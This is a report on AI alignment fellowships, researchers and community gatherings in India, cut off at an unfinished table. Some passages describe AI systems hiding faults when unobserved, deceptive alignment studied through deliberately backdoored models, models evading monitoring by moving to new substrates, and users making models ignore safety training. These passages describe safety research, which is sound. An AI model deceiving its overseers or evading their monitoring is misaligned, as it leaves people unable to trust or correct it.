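| SPAR, spring 2026 | 16 February to 16 May, 5 to 20 hours a week | Mentoring | Yes, remotely |

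### How many applicants get in

Few programmes publish acceptance rates, and those that do measure different things. The lowest published rate is for a fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that it accepted about 1 in 100 applicants. Ten people took part, which implies roughly a thousand applications. The fellows came from eight countries, including India, and worked for three months with mentors from universities and Google DeepMind.

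A 1% acceptance rate can understate a person's chance of entering the field. Someone who applies to five fellowships and gets into one is counted as a rejection four times, and a funded place on a new programme may attract many applicants with only a passing interest in the subject. Still, ten places is very few, and an Indian applicant would be unwise to rely on any single programme of that size.

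The odds at SPAR are better. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR's mentors assess each application separately, and extra attempts alone would produce about this increase. If someone who applies to two projects has a 13% chance of getting a place, each application has about a 7% chance, and six independent applications would give them a chance of about 35%. The figures therefore support applying to many projects, but they don't show that people who do so are better candidates.

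Choosing a less popular project probably helps too. SPAR's most popular project that autumn received 249 applications, and its least popular received five. SPAR also advises technical applicants to work through ARENA's curriculum and reproduce published papers. People can do both from India without anyone's permission. The INI Team says Indian applicants lose opportunities because they lack research training, and this work would help address that.

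Other programmes publish less about admissions. ERA plans to take about 30 to 35 fellows for Winter 2027 but doesn't give the number of applicants. MATS gives no overall admission rate. It reports that about 80% of fellows who apply for its funded extension of six to twelve months get it, but those fellows have already passed the main selection.

Applying to MATS can easily take several days, and applicants may get nothing for it. They first write two answers of up to about 600 words each and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the main technical track may then face a coding assessment of three to five hours, followed by interviews or further tests set by mentors. MATS may disqualify applicants who use a language model to write their answers, except where it expressly allows this.

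### What happens to fellows afterwards

MATS says 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. Anthropic told applicants for its May and July 2026 cohorts that more than 40% of earlier fellows had received full-time offers. Later that year, Business Today reported a range of 25% to 50% for previous cohorts, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure but may mean the rate was much lower for some cohorts.

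*Where do AI safety fellows go*, an independent analysis, reached a similar conclusion. It drew on 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and GovAI, and estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. It calls the estimate directional, because it came from quick work with AI tools and a subjective judgement about which jobs counted. The sample covered only people who had listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter pointed out that it included 218 people from MATS, although MATS claims 446 alumni, and suggested that people who leave the field may drop the fellowship from their profiles, which would make the true proportion lower.

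A programme that accepts a small share of its applicants will choose people who were already likely to find work in the field, so none of these high employment rates shows how much difference the fellowship made. None of the nine programmes was Indian, and the published results do not separate alumni by country, so they are not a good guide to how an average fellow from India does after the programme.

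The same data suggest that one fellowship is often not enough, since about a fifth of the alumni had done at least one other. *Where do AI safety fellows go* found that 20.2% of ERA alumni went on to a further fellowship, while 15.1% of MATS alumni had completed one beforehand. It also found 13 people who had moved directly between SPAR and MATS. An Indian citizen who does several fellowships in person may need a new visa for each, and will spend longer on temporary stipends.

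### A hypothetical student's route

Suppose Meera is a 20-year-old in her third year of a computer science degree at an Indian college, with an Indian passport and no right to work abroad. If her college has a programme like the one AISCF IIT Delhi ran in 2023, which was free and open to every student at the institute, she can start there. If not, she needs an online course. AI Safety India would have admitted her without any background in the subject, and she could have fitted its six to ten hours a week around her degree. But its last intake with a public call was in June 2025, so she may have to take a course run from abroad.

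SPAR is her first realistic chance to do research. She meets the entry rules, needs no visa, and can choose a project that takes as little as five hours a week. The round runs through her spring semester, which is inconvenient but manageable. She applies to six projects and, if she is typical, has about a one-in-three chance of a place. If she gets one, she ends the year with a piece of research and a mentor who might act as one of the two referees whose contact details MATS asks for.

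In her fourth year, Meera applies to ERA and MATS. Both accept applicants of her age and nationality and can help her get a visa. The obstacle is now her degree, because the winter programmes run from January into March or April, during term. ERA requires students to arrange a break from their studies and will write a supporting letter, but her college has to agree. MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates work 20 hours a week, but not if they need a J-1 visa, so she could do this only remotely and with her mentor's consent.

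If the college refuses, the student has to wait until she graduates. Campus recruitment happens before then, and her family may reasonably prefer a permanent job to ten or twelve weeks in England or California. She can still apply to ERA after taking a job, since it accepts working professionals who can get leave, but a new graduate may find it hard to ask for leave in her first year at a software company.

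If a student from India goes to MATS after graduating and her project does well, she can apply for a paid extension of six to twelve months, which she could do from India if her mentor agreed. Anthropic's fellowship remains closed to her unless she separately obtains work authorisation in one of its three countries and moves there. She can also apply for a permanent job at Anthropic, which may sponsor her visa if it makes her an offer. Up to this point, timing has been an obstacle more often than eligibility rules, and most of the people who could hire her are outside India.

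### Whether these programmes export talent

These programmes could be criticised for finding able people in India, training them and sending them abroad. The design of Impact Academy's fellowship supports this criticism, since all four partners it named are based in the United States or Britain, and fellows who did well were supposed to have the chance to stay. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* includes selected former fellows at about twenty organisations, none of them Indian. This is weaker evidence, because ERA chose which alumni to feature and recruits from many countries, but it shows that a career that begins in Cambridge is likely to continue outside India.

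Fellowships abroad draw few people away from alignment jobs in India, because India has few such jobs. Respondents to the 2025 conference survey often complained about the lack of openings relevant to India. A graduate who turns down a place in Berkeley is therefore more likely to leave the field for software engineering than to become an alignment researcher in Bengaluru. Some related work does exist in India. *Young Ambassador, Technology and Society Program, Carnegie India* advertised a full-time, one-year post in New Delhi for recent graduates, but the post was in policy rather than alignment research, and its subjects ranged from AI to space and semiconductors.

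How much it matters that researchers leave India depends on the purpose of field-building. If the aim is to reduce catastrophic AI risk, sending people to the strongest groups makes sense, because it matters little where a good researcher works. But each departure also removes a possible mentor, which is a loss if the aim is to build an Indian research community, and the lack of mentors is part of why the next student has to leave. Someone can hold both aims, but a programme with money for only a few fellows has to favour one.

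For most young researchers, the reply seems stronger than the charge because they have so few alternatives at home. It is less convincing for organisers. Student groups in India often depend on one or two people, so sending one of them abroad can close a group, while the loss of a single engineer has no visible effect on the software industry. Remote work reduces this harm, because someone employed by a foreign organisation can still help train people in India, as Axiom's research manager at FAR AI did.

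A fellowship in Cape Town is a possible model for India. The Cooperative AI Foundation provided funding and research oversight, and AI Safety South Africa ran the fellowship locally, with foreign mentors and several other backers. AI Safety India's planned research fellowship would have been similar. Indian fellows in such a programme would not need a visa and could meet one another, and some might stay to teach the next cohort. But the programme would end after a few months, and unless someone in India was ready to employ the fellows, the best of them would then apply for positions in Berkeley and London, with stronger applications than before.

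## Alignment research done from India

India has few employers for alignment researchers, so those who work there usually rely on an organisation abroad for a salary, a mentor or a grant, and some combine several of these. Their research includes small experiments on language models and an ambitious attempt to change how alignment researchers define their terms.

### Working arrangements

Some researchers work for an organisation abroad while staying involved in India. The FAR AI engineer also managed research at Axiom Futures, although it is unclear how much of his FAR AI work he did from India. Sahoo, an independent researcher in Cuttack, in the eastern state of Odisha, has had a looser arrangement as a contractor for Outlier AI since April 2025. He designs synthetic datasets for training and evaluating models, which is not necessarily alignment research.

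Sahoo also became a remote policy fellow of the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative in February 2025. That August he joined a programme run by EleutherAI, an open-source research group, where he worked on prompts that make language models invent fewer facts. From December to February he was in MARS, a mentorship programme based in Cambridge, England. He and a professor at the University of Sussex submitted a paper from the programme on how agents trained by reinforcement learning represent their beliefs. He doesn't describe MARS as remote, so he may have spent part of it in Cambridge.

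Small grants fund his independent projects. He reports receiving $16,500 between October 2025 and June 2026: $500 from Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons; $6,000 from the AI company Martian; and $10,000 from AIM Intelligence in South Korea. The largest grant was for compute, so he couldn't use it for living expenses.

Students and engineers can start part time through AI Safety Camp, which runs three-month online research projects. Aditya Adiga joined one called Autostructures in early 2025 and continued the work at Groundless, the community behind the live theory agenda. He has tested his software at a retreat in India, but it is unclear where he lives.

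Other engineers pause their jobs for a full-time fellowship. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a research engineer at Sarvam AI, the Indian model developer, whose project was "How beliefs about oversight shape AI behavior". An experiment on this might give a model the same task twice and change only what it is told about whether anyone will check the result. ERA rarely allows remote participation, so she probably worked in Cambridge.

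Her earlier work at Sarvam may be a better example of alignment research in India. She was one of 15 people who built a language model from scratch there, and she studied character training, which shapes a model's manner and values, across 22 Indian languages. According to her ERA Fellowship profile, this work improved both safety and conversational quality, but the profile gives no measurements. A company can employ someone on problems close to alignment without advertising an alignment job, so a count of alignment organisations would not include her.

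### Experiments from Cuttack

Sahoo's most concrete result concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. His project, AdverSplay-GRPO, uses Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He left the model's original weights unchanged and trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on top of them. The project's description as "adversarial self-play" suggests that one adapter learned to provoke sycophantic answers while the other learned to resist, so the challenge grew as the model improved.

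The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation, compares several answers to the same prompt. If answer *i* earns a reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a user insists on a false claim and the model writes four answers. One corrects the user and gets a reward of 1, while three agree and get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correction has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Because the answers are compared with each other, the researcher doesn't need a second large network to estimate what reward to expect.

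Sahoo reports that sycophancy fell by 89.3%, but his summary doesn't state the starting rate. If the reduction is relative, a model that originally gave in to half of the false claims would give in to about 5% after training, and one that gave in to 10% would give in to about 1%. A model that contradicted everyone would also score well on false claims, so readers need to know how the trained model treats users who are right. They also need to know whether he measured sycophancy with new kinds of prompts or with ones like those the adversary had produced in training. He has put model checkpoints, datasets and evaluation materials online, which should let others check the figure.

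In a second project, for a hackathon in March 2026, Sahoo looked for "geometric fingerprints" of deceptive alignment in models that write code. Deceptive alignment is a failure of inner alignment in which the system conceals its real goal. Sahoo used backdoored models, which are deliberately trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appears, so there was a known answer to test a detector against. But deception that develops by itself may leave different traces from a planted backdoor, so a detector that finds backdoors could miss it. Sahoo gives no detection rate.

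He also gave a talk in 2026 at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where he proposed that institutions should have a veto over AI systems as a basic tool of governance. He claims more than 20 publications and lists 12 accepted papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them at workshops. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conferences, so the list is better evidence of his productivity than of established findings. Still, he takes part in the field's discussions from a city with no known alignment group.

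### Live theory and fixed definitions

The research agenda most visible among Indian organisers is more philosophical. Its supporters call it live theory, and they call the wider approach groundless alignment. *Scaling what used not to scale*, a sympathetic essay, credits a researcher named Sahil with starting it. Sahil has given a series of talks at a residential centre in England, and collaborators presented a related poster in Tokyo, so the agenda is not specifically Indian. Prasad, EA India's alignment coordinator, is one of its main organisers.

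Researchers usually apply an idea to a new setting by finding what several cases have in common, stating it as a definition or an equation, and filling in the variables for the next case. Groundless argues that this kind of abstraction works badly for concepts such as deception, because the details it removes are often what make an act deceptive. It also argues that fixed formal definitions will not keep pace with AI systems that adapt their strategies.

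A simplified example shows how a definition can fail. Suppose a developer defines deception as being less honest when unobserved, and measures it in a coding agent as:

*D* = P(reports a fault, given that it thinks it is watched) − P(reports a fault, given that it thinks it is unwatched)

An agent that always reports faults and an agent that always hides them both score zero on *D*, so training an agent to reduce *D* could produce either one. An interpretability researcher might instead call an agent deceptive when its internal state represents a fault that it denies in its report. This definition covers the agent that always hides faults, but it depends on a reliable way to read the agent's internal state, and it may stop working when the developer moves to a model that stores information differently.

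Both definitions express the same rough idea, that the agent creates a belief it has reason to think false, but neither can be turned into the other by changing a few variables. Supporters of live theory conclude that researchers should keep the rough idea and produce a formal definition for each setting as they need it.

In their method, an expert writes a "theory-prompt" that explains an insight through some mix of examples, informal argument and mathematics. Someone who wants to use the insight writes an "application-prompt" describing the system and the problem, and an AI model combines the two into a definition, a mathematical model or a test. Groundless compares this to having a language model write a different conference invitation to each person from one set of instructions, instead of using a mail merge to insert each name into the same letter.

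Humans still supply the insights, and Groundless distinguishes this approach from building autonomous "AI scientists". In its plans, Groundless assumes there will be a period when AI is cheap, fast and fairly reliable but only moderately intelligent. If that period is very short, researchers will have little time to use the method before AI systems can supply the insights too.

### The problem of changing substrates

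*Management of Substrate-Specific AI Capabilities*, a paper of about 12,700 words by Matt Farr and colleagues, appears to be the agenda's most developed written argument. A substrate is whatever a system is built from or runs on, such as a model architecture or type of chip. Groundless reports in *Research* that ILIAD, an alignment conference, accepted the paper and that BlueDot Impact uses it in a technical course.

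According to the paper, interpretability findings may hold only for the substrate on which researchers obtained them. A system that can modify itself or move its computation elsewhere may no longer use the structures that a monitoring tool was built to read. Researchers can instead look for principles that apply to any intelligent agent, but these leave out details that matter in practice.

Sorting algorithms show how a general formula can leave out useful details. Quicksort and mergesort both typically need a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n* to sort *n* items, but quicksort often runs faster on an ordinary processor because it makes better use of the small, fast memory beside it. A programmer who knew only the formula would have no reason to prefer quicksort. People who optimise software for new chips have to adapt it to such details by hand, and supporters of live theory hope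 AI will make this kind of work quick.

They expect advanced AI to use the same flexibility to evade oversight, so safety researchers would need tools that adapt at least as fast. This worry about interpretability is plausible, but it doesn't establish that generated definitions are the remedy, since researchers could also retest their existing tools on every new model.

### Live Conversational Threads

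*Live Conversational Threads* (Adiga, 2025) describes software that captures ideas from researchers' conversations and turns them into mathematics. Researchers often have useful ideas in conversation long before they write them down formally. Adiga draws on the mathematician Terence Tao, who has written that experienced mathematicians work largely by intuition and translate the results into formal language afterwards.

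The software divides a live conversation into threads and draws them as a graph. Each node is a topic with a short summary, and each arrow shows how one topic led to another. The arrows never form a loop, so the software has to add a new node when speakers return to an earlier subject. Participants can mark an idea as promising, either aloud or through the interface, and the software highlights it in green.

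Another researcher can then choose a marked idea and describe where they want to use it. An interpretability researcher and someone who tests finished models could start from the same remark about deception and get different formal definitions. In Adiga's demonstration, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a diagram of causes and feedback loops from one thread. For another output, DeepSeek Prover v2 wrote a mathematical proof, and a second model, Kimina Prover, used it to produce a version that the proof-checking program Lean could verify.

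Adiga expected the mathematics to improve, and newer models have since overtaken the ones he used. He tried the tool at the Ooty retreat in June 2025, where participants watched a graph of their digressions grow on a screen. The longer-term plan was for researchers to notice a new evasive behaviour, generate a definition in the same conversation, then refine that definition and pass it to the people who monitor AI systems, whereas publishing a paper on the behaviour could take months.

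### The planned 2025 residency

The developers kept working on their prototypes after the Autostructures project ended. In *Groundless Alignment Residency 2025*, Prasad proposed bringing them together for three or four weeks, "likely in India", to combine three of the prototypes into products other people could use.

The first was Adiga's conversation software. The second was Vibe Decoding, a tool by Jayson Amati for spotting AI output that looks relevant but isn't. The third was a platform by Aayush Kucheria and Kuil Schoneveld for "soloware", software that an AI model builds for one person's needs. Its users would share ways of displaying text and credit the designers whose ideas they borrowed. The tools would complement one another, since the conversation software can generate many formal definitions and people need a way to reject the irrelevant ones.

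Prasad also wanted the residents to practise what he called the right relationship with AI models. He quoted the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who argued that alignment aims at a particular relationship between humans and AI, and that people can't engineer a relationship from a distance. This is why Prasad wanted an in-person residency for a group that already worked online.

The project had raised half its target, and Prasad had warned that a shortfall could prevent some fellows from attending. It is unclear whether the residency took place. In a November 2025 post, Adiga thanked people who tested his tool at two retreats but didn't mention a residency.

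### How live theory could be tested

If a fixed definition of deception misses a clear case, its author can see that it was wrong. A supporter of live theory can instead blame a generated definition's miss on context left out of the application-prompt, then generate another definition. The method can't fail unless its supporters say beforehand what would count against it.

The proof assistant Lean can check that a conclusion follows from a definition, but not whether the definition describes deception. Adiga accepts that a definition's relevance becomes more important as AI makes formal definitions easier to produce, and refers readers to Amati's work on relevance. But if an expert needs an hour to judge each definition, much of the promised speed is lost.

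A direct test would be fairly simple. One group could monitor models for deception using a published definition, and a second could use definitions generated from a theory-prompt. Both would then monitor a new model that deceives in a way they had not seen before. The researchers would count how many deceptive acts each group caught, how many honest acts it wrongly flagged, and how many hours of expert work it needed. A third group should ask an AI model for a detector without giving it a theory-prompt. Otherwise, good results might show only that AI models are good at writing detectors.

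Groundless lists 14 outputs, and none is an experiment like this. They are two videos demonstrating prototypes, nine videos of talks and discussions, two articles and a poster. The demonstrations are evidence that the tools can be built, but they don't show that they help researchers find dangerous behaviour.

Supporters can reply that the work is at a very early stage. *Scaling what used not to scale* acknowledges that live theory barely exists yet and attributes this to a lack of imagination. Supporters can also point to economics, where researchers have developed the idea that inflation comes from conflict over relative prices in several models. This is a good precedent for keeping an idea separate from any one formal version of it. But the economists chose and checked those models themselves, while live theory proposes to have AI generate models in large numbers.

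The group has made one prediction that events could disprove. Groundless (2025) invited applicants to a project called AI 2037, which explores the claim that AI will keep struggling to have "integrity" for some time, even as it becomes more intelligent and more agentic. Participants would make specific bets and forecasts and collect evidence on both sides. One argument for the claim is that a mind inside a simulation would find it hard to act on learning that it was in one. Demski, who has recorded a series of discussions with Sahil, is unconvinced by this argument. Events may also count against the prediction, since a fellow in ERA's summer 2026 cohort was already designing tests based on "recent loss of control incidents".

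It is unclear whether AI 2037 has published any forecasts. Accurate forecasts would support the group's view of how AI will develop, but someone would still have to show that generated definitions work better than fixed ones.

An AI system could also be sensitive to context without being aligned. For example, a manipulative system could tailor its behaviour closely to each victim. Groundless uses "sensitivity" to include care for the other person, so such a system would count as insensitive. This clears up the terminology, but researchers still have to find a way to make an AI system care, which was already a large part of what alignment research was trying to do.

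### New laboratories and company offices

Red Arc Labs is trying to establish an alignment laboratory in India. Wadhwa, who represents it on Manifund, says its subject is interpretability under adversarial conditions, such as when a user tries to make a model ignore its safety training. The group wants to study the internal process that leads to a harmful answer and use what it learns to monitor and control models. This could improve on checking answers alone, because a monitor might detect the problem before the model has finished acting.

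Wadhwa argues that India needs such a group because it is adopting AI quickly, while most of the major organisations are in Britain and the United States. His request for a grant to fund the laboratory and a fellowship was still awaiting the website's approval. It is unclear whether Red Arc Labs has staff or research results.

Young researchers can also get experience at laboratories with a broader focus. Lossfunk, in Bengaluru, studies foundational questions about AI, the brain and the nature of reality. It offers a one-year pre- or postdoctoral fellowship, internships of three to six months for students, and a six-week residency. None of these is specifically about alignment, but a student could learn to run experiments there. They could also work beside other researchers, which most remote fellowships can't offer.

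The Indian offices of large AI companies could provide permanent jobs, but it is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind employs alignment researchers in India. Having an office there is weak evidence that a company does, since companies also open offices for sales, policy and engineering. Microsoft has a research laboratory in India, and Microsoft's listed 2026 papers include one on running AI agents efficiently and another on making a language model give the same output each time. The second could help people who evaluate models reproduce a failure exactly. Neither title describes the paper as alignment research.

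### What distance costs

Distance probably affects compute less than any other part of the work. Sahoo rents processors online from Lambda Labs and Modal, as a researcher in California might. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen3-32B take up about 64 gigabytes, too much for most personal computers but within the capacity of one of the larger rented processors. Leaving those weights frozen also saves the memory needed to update them. The difficulty is paying in dollars. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, his $10,000 compute grant would rent one processor for 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous use. A researcher without a grant or an employer would have to choose much smaller experiments.

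Time zones make some mentors easier to work with than others. India is four and a half hours ahead of London in summer and five and a half in winter, so a morning meeting in Britain falls in the Indian afternoon. India is twelve and a half or thirteen and a half hours ahead of California, so 9 a.m. in Berkeley is 9.30 or 10.30 p.m. in India. Sahil and Demski's online discussion of live theory in September 2025 began at 11 a.m. in San Francisco, which was 7 p.m. in London and 11.30 p.m. in India. A weekly meeting at that hour would be tiring for someone with a day job.

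Remote researchers also have fewer chances to ask a small question or hear about a job. A student who gets a strange graph at home may wait for the next weekly call to ask about it, and may spend the days until then on a mistake that someone in a shared office could have pointed out in a minute. People can meet experts who visit India, as Sahoo did when he discussed a paper on supervising stronger AI systems with an MIT researcher at IIT Madras. But one conversation rarely gives an expert enough evidence to write a strong reference.

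Hackathons can help people who lack references, because organisers can judge a finished project without knowing its author. Sahoo lists seven between June 2025 and March 2026, all remote. The first, on how systems choose which language model should answer a question, led to his $6,000 grant from Martian and an internship offer from Apart Research. This route favours people who can spend many weekends on projects, which someone supporting a family on an ordinary engineering job may not be able to do.

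## Retreats and meetups, and what they show about the community's size

Nobody has published a count of the people in India who work on AI alignment or follow it closely. The best evidence comes from events, because organisers often report how many people applied, registered or attended. These figures measure different things, and some are easy to misread.

### The second Ooty retreat

The best-documented gathering is the second retreat in Ooty, which ran from 23 to 29 June 2025. Twenty-five people applied. The two organisers held separate video calls with applicants to reduce bias, then chose 15 who seemed enthusiastic and understood what the week would involve. Each participant contributed about $35 and got three meals a day.

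More people were probably interested than the 25 who applied, because the deadline was six days before the start. Some participants later said they would have liked at least a month's notice. But the invitation welcomed non-technical people of all worldviews, so applying didn't show much commitment to alignment. One organiser called this retreat their first event with more than ten people, so the first retreat, in June 2024, was presumably smaller.

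The days began with optional meditation at 8.30 and included regular afternoon walks. Talks covered machine learning, the alignment field and its funders, and the case that superintelligence would threaten human survival. In another session, participants tried to argue for accelerating AI so convincingly that a supporter would think they agreed. The organisers thought a practical demonstration of software that connects language models to other programs did the most to make people feel that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near.

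They also singled out a workshop on updating beliefs. Participants gave probabilities, discussed new evidence and revised their answers, and the workshop used Brier scores to judge them. For a yes-or-no question, the score is:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability a person gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the method penalises confident mistakes heavily. The organisers say that in a separate session on prediction markets, the group anticipated AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened the following month. The organisers give no probabilities, and one success is little evidence of how good the group's forecasts were overall.

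Participants disagreed about how fast AI would improve once it could do research. One argued that AI scientists could run in parallel, share memory and modify themselves, so an intelligence explosion would soon follow. Another replied that progress in nature tends to flatten out, so AI would need repeated breakthroughs to keep improving. This participant doubted that a server full of Einsteins could produce a system as far above humans as humans are above insects. The underlying disagreement was about whether large numbers of capable researchers can keep finding breakthroughs.

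The group spent much of the week building software with AI coding assistants. They made a timer for their discussions, because people who felt strongly about a point lost track of how long they had been talking. Three people built a game about misinformation during an election, in which the player pursues a secret objective with limited resources and a language model controls everyone else. One participant built a tool that translates light novels, a type of popular Asian fiction, to suit each reader's vocabulary. The group also wrote a shared document of AGI scenarios and made forecasts on Manifold, a prediction market.

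The organisers listed several of these projects as still active after the retreat, but it is unclear how long they lasted. None is an alignment research result. That is reasonable for an event whose first objective was to build a community, but it makes the retreat better evidence of interest than of research capacity.

The organisers acknowledged that putting beginners in the same sessions as people who had read about alignment for years caused problems. The experienced participants sat through basic explanations, and the newcomers got lost when the discussion moved on. The organisers suggested entry requirements or parallel tracks. Either would be difficult at this scale, since splitting 15 people into two tracks leaves seven or eight in each, and a strict entry requirement might leave too few people for a retreat.

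Sessions also overran, which shortened breaks and left no time for some later events. Planned sessions on AI's economic effects and on routes to AGI other than language models never took place. The house had no quiet space for one-to-one conversations, and most people slept through the meditation. The organisers tried to take part while handling logistics, and listed burnout among the problems. They concluded that they needed more volunteers, with some compensation, and planned an improved retreat for 2026. It is unclear whether that retreat took place.

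### The February 2026 events

The AI Impact Summit in Delhi gave people interested in AI safety a reason to meet. On 4 February, BlueDot Impact presented an online event about work in India, with short talks and networking from 9 p.m. to 11.15 p.m. Its registration page listed 107 people as going and three places remaining, so the limit was probably 110 at that point.

*Inside EA India* reports 130 registrations and 70 attendees for an online AI safety event that February. It doesn't name the event, but the month, format and approximate length match BlueDot's. If they were the same event, the organisers must have admitted more people after reaching the original limit.

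The Delhi mixer followed on 17 February. Pandey and colleagues required approval to attend and asked for "demonstrable interest" in AI safety, broadly defined. About 80 people registered, and the organisers say 30 to 40 came. Another 15 to 20 were on a waiting list because the venue was too small.

The introductions were chaotic, so the organisers moved people to tables on different themes. Separate tables discussed threat models, expected capabilities, and whether AI development should pause. The organisers concluded that the community was larger than they had expected, but that people working on AI safety in India often didn't know about one another.

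A WhatsApp group of around 180 people also formed to coordinate during the summit. Members built tools for sorting through the summit's schedule, which was hard to search on the official website. The group is probably the closest thing the community has to a membership list, but joining takes a few seconds and some members may have wanted help only for that week. EA India's WhatsApp community, which covers all causes, had about 360 members by spring 2026, and an unknown number of people belong to both.

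### The June 2026 hackathon

Apart Research ran the Global South AI Safety Hackathon from 19 to 21 June 2026, with 17 local hubs in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical AI safety, security, responsible AI or governance. Bengaluru and New Delhi had hubs.

The Bengaluru leg of the *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* met in an office tower, on a campus that Electric Sheep's *Code for Compassion Campus* describes as an accelerator for start-ups working on climate, animal protection and AI security. Before the hackathon, the event page listed 81 people as going. Secure AI Futures Lab hosted the New Delhi leg at IIT Delhi and has not published an attendance figure on that leg's event page.

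*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, an organiser's account, compares all the event's sites. Teams that gave New Delhi as their location submitted 21 of the 216 projects, more than at any other hub, and teams that gave Bengaluru submitted 14. Together the two cities accounted for 16% of submissions, though some of those teams may have taken part remotely.

Neither hub had a winner or an honourable mention, and each placed two projects in the top 20%. If Indian projects had been typical of the whole competition, about seven would have placed in the top 20%, so four is a weak result. But 35 typical projects would place four or fewer there about one time in seven by chance. The whole Asia-Pacific region also had only two winning places.

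The project totals give a rough count of people. At the Bogotá hub, 25 people submitted 11 projects, about 2.3 people per project. If Indian teams were the same size, about 80 people finished a project in the two cities, 32 of them in Bengaluru. Many were probably new to the subject. Of the 13 Bogotá participants who answered a survey before the event, nine had done no more than take a course or read about AI safety.

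It is unclear how many people came to EAGxIndia in Delhi that September, or how many of them were interested in AI.

### Why registrations overstate attendance

The mixer's event page now reads "81 Went", about twice the number of people the organisers saw. The event website probably changes "Going" to "Went" after the date, without checking who came. The same thing seems to have happened with an animal-welfare hackathon in July 2025. The page for Electric Sheep's *Code 4 Compassion Mumbai* shows 255 people as having gone, while Free Press Journal's *Code 4 Compassion* reported around 150 participants in 25 teams.

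| Event | Registered, accepted or listed | Came | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online AI safety event, February 2026 | 130 | 70 | 54% |
| Delhi mixer, February 2026 | 81 | 30 to 40 | 37% to 49% |
| Mumbai animal-welfare hackathon, July 2025 | 255 | About 150 | 59% |
| Bogotá hackathon hub, June 2026 | About 60 | 33 | 55% |

It is easy to register for a free event and then not attend. The Bogotá organiser expected this and accepted about 60 people for roughly 40 places, but only 33 came on the first day.

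These proportions suggest that 30 to 48 of the 81 people listed for the Bengaluru hackathon attended. The estimate from project totals, 32, falls within that range. Both methods are crude, but both suggest that a few dozen people attended.

Someone who signs up for an AI safety event and then misses it has still heard of the subject and taken the time to register. Registrations therefore help to estimate how many people are curious, while attendance is a better guide to how many are active.

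### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second sample. If half the second sample carry marks, the first sample was probably about half the fish in the lake. The same method works with two lists of names. If *n₁* and *n₂* are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of people on both, the estimated population is:

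*N* = (*n₁* × *n₂*) / *m*

The page for BlueDot's online event listed 107 people, and the mixer's listed 81. If 40 people were on both lists, about half of the mixer's list had also signed up for the online event. The 107 people would then be about half of the community, which gives an estimate of 217. If only 20 people were on both, the estimate doubles to 433.

The real overlap between the two lists is unknown, so neither number is a finding. The lists show only that between 107 and 188 different people signed up for at least one of the events. The organisers could quickly compare the lists and publish only the number of matches, which would not identify anyone.

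Even then, the estimate would probably be too low, because the method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. The two events appear to have shared an organiser, who probably invited many of the same contacts to both. Keen people also tend to sign up for both. If the true population were 400, independent lists would share about 22 names. If common contacts raised the overlap to 43, the formula would estimate only about 200 people.

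Other errors could make the estimate too high. The summit brought people to Delhi from abroad, and some may have registered for the mixer despite having no connection with India's community. The estimate would also be too high if people in Bengaluru joined the online event but couldn't travel to Delhi, while the mixer drew mainly Delhi residents who had skipped the call. The bias from shared organisers is probably larger, but nobody can check this without the names.

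The formula also estimates only how many people might sign up for such an event. A specialist in responsible AI who had never thought about catastrophic risk could register for the mixer, and a student who reads alignment papers on their own might never hear of it.

### What surveys and directories add

Surveys by country give much smaller numbers. LessWrong's unofficial annual survey had 11 respondents from India in 2023 and three in 2024. Total responses also halved, from 558 to 279, and the organiser said he had put less effort into publicising the second survey, so the fall is poor evidence that Indian readership shrank. The survey also covers everyone who uses the forum, including people who ignore its posts about AI.

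Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* gives no separate figure for India. In a reply to a reader, one of them estimated that people in low- and middle-income countries made up about 7% of the sample, and that about half of those were in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. On that estimate, India's share was below about 3.5%. Neither survey can measure the size of a national community, because both depend on who happens to see and answer them.

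The EA India survey reached more people in the country, and 24 of the 58 who answered a question about engagement called themselves heavily involved in effective altruism. But *Inside EA India* reports that 27 of 55 people were unsure where to find information about effective altruism or EA India. If even people in the network have trouble finding its announcements, event lists probably miss many others.

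The number of course applicants would also help in estimating the community's size, but neither AI Safety India nor Axiom Futures has published it. EA India's first mentoring round, in January 2026, had 15 applicants and five matches across all causes. The volunteer directory lists alignment groups rather than people, so it doesn't provide a headcount either.

A better count of paid staff may be coming. In spring 2026 a contractor for MATS tried to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its headcount, and expected MATS to publish the results later that year. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor's personal account, explains why this was hard. Some people worked for several organisations and could be counted more than once. Contractors could be missed altogether, as the author was. Many projects had a website stating their purpose but showed no sign of later activity.

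All these problems would affect a count for India. The FAR AI engineer who also worked for Axiom Futures could appear twice, and Sahoo, who lives on contracts and small grants, might not appear. An organisation's headcount also doesn't show which country its remote staff live in.

### An estimate for 2026

The community's size depends on how much involvement counts as membership. The ranges below are rough judgements from the evidence above, and the true figures could fall outside them.

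| Level of involvement | Rough number in 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
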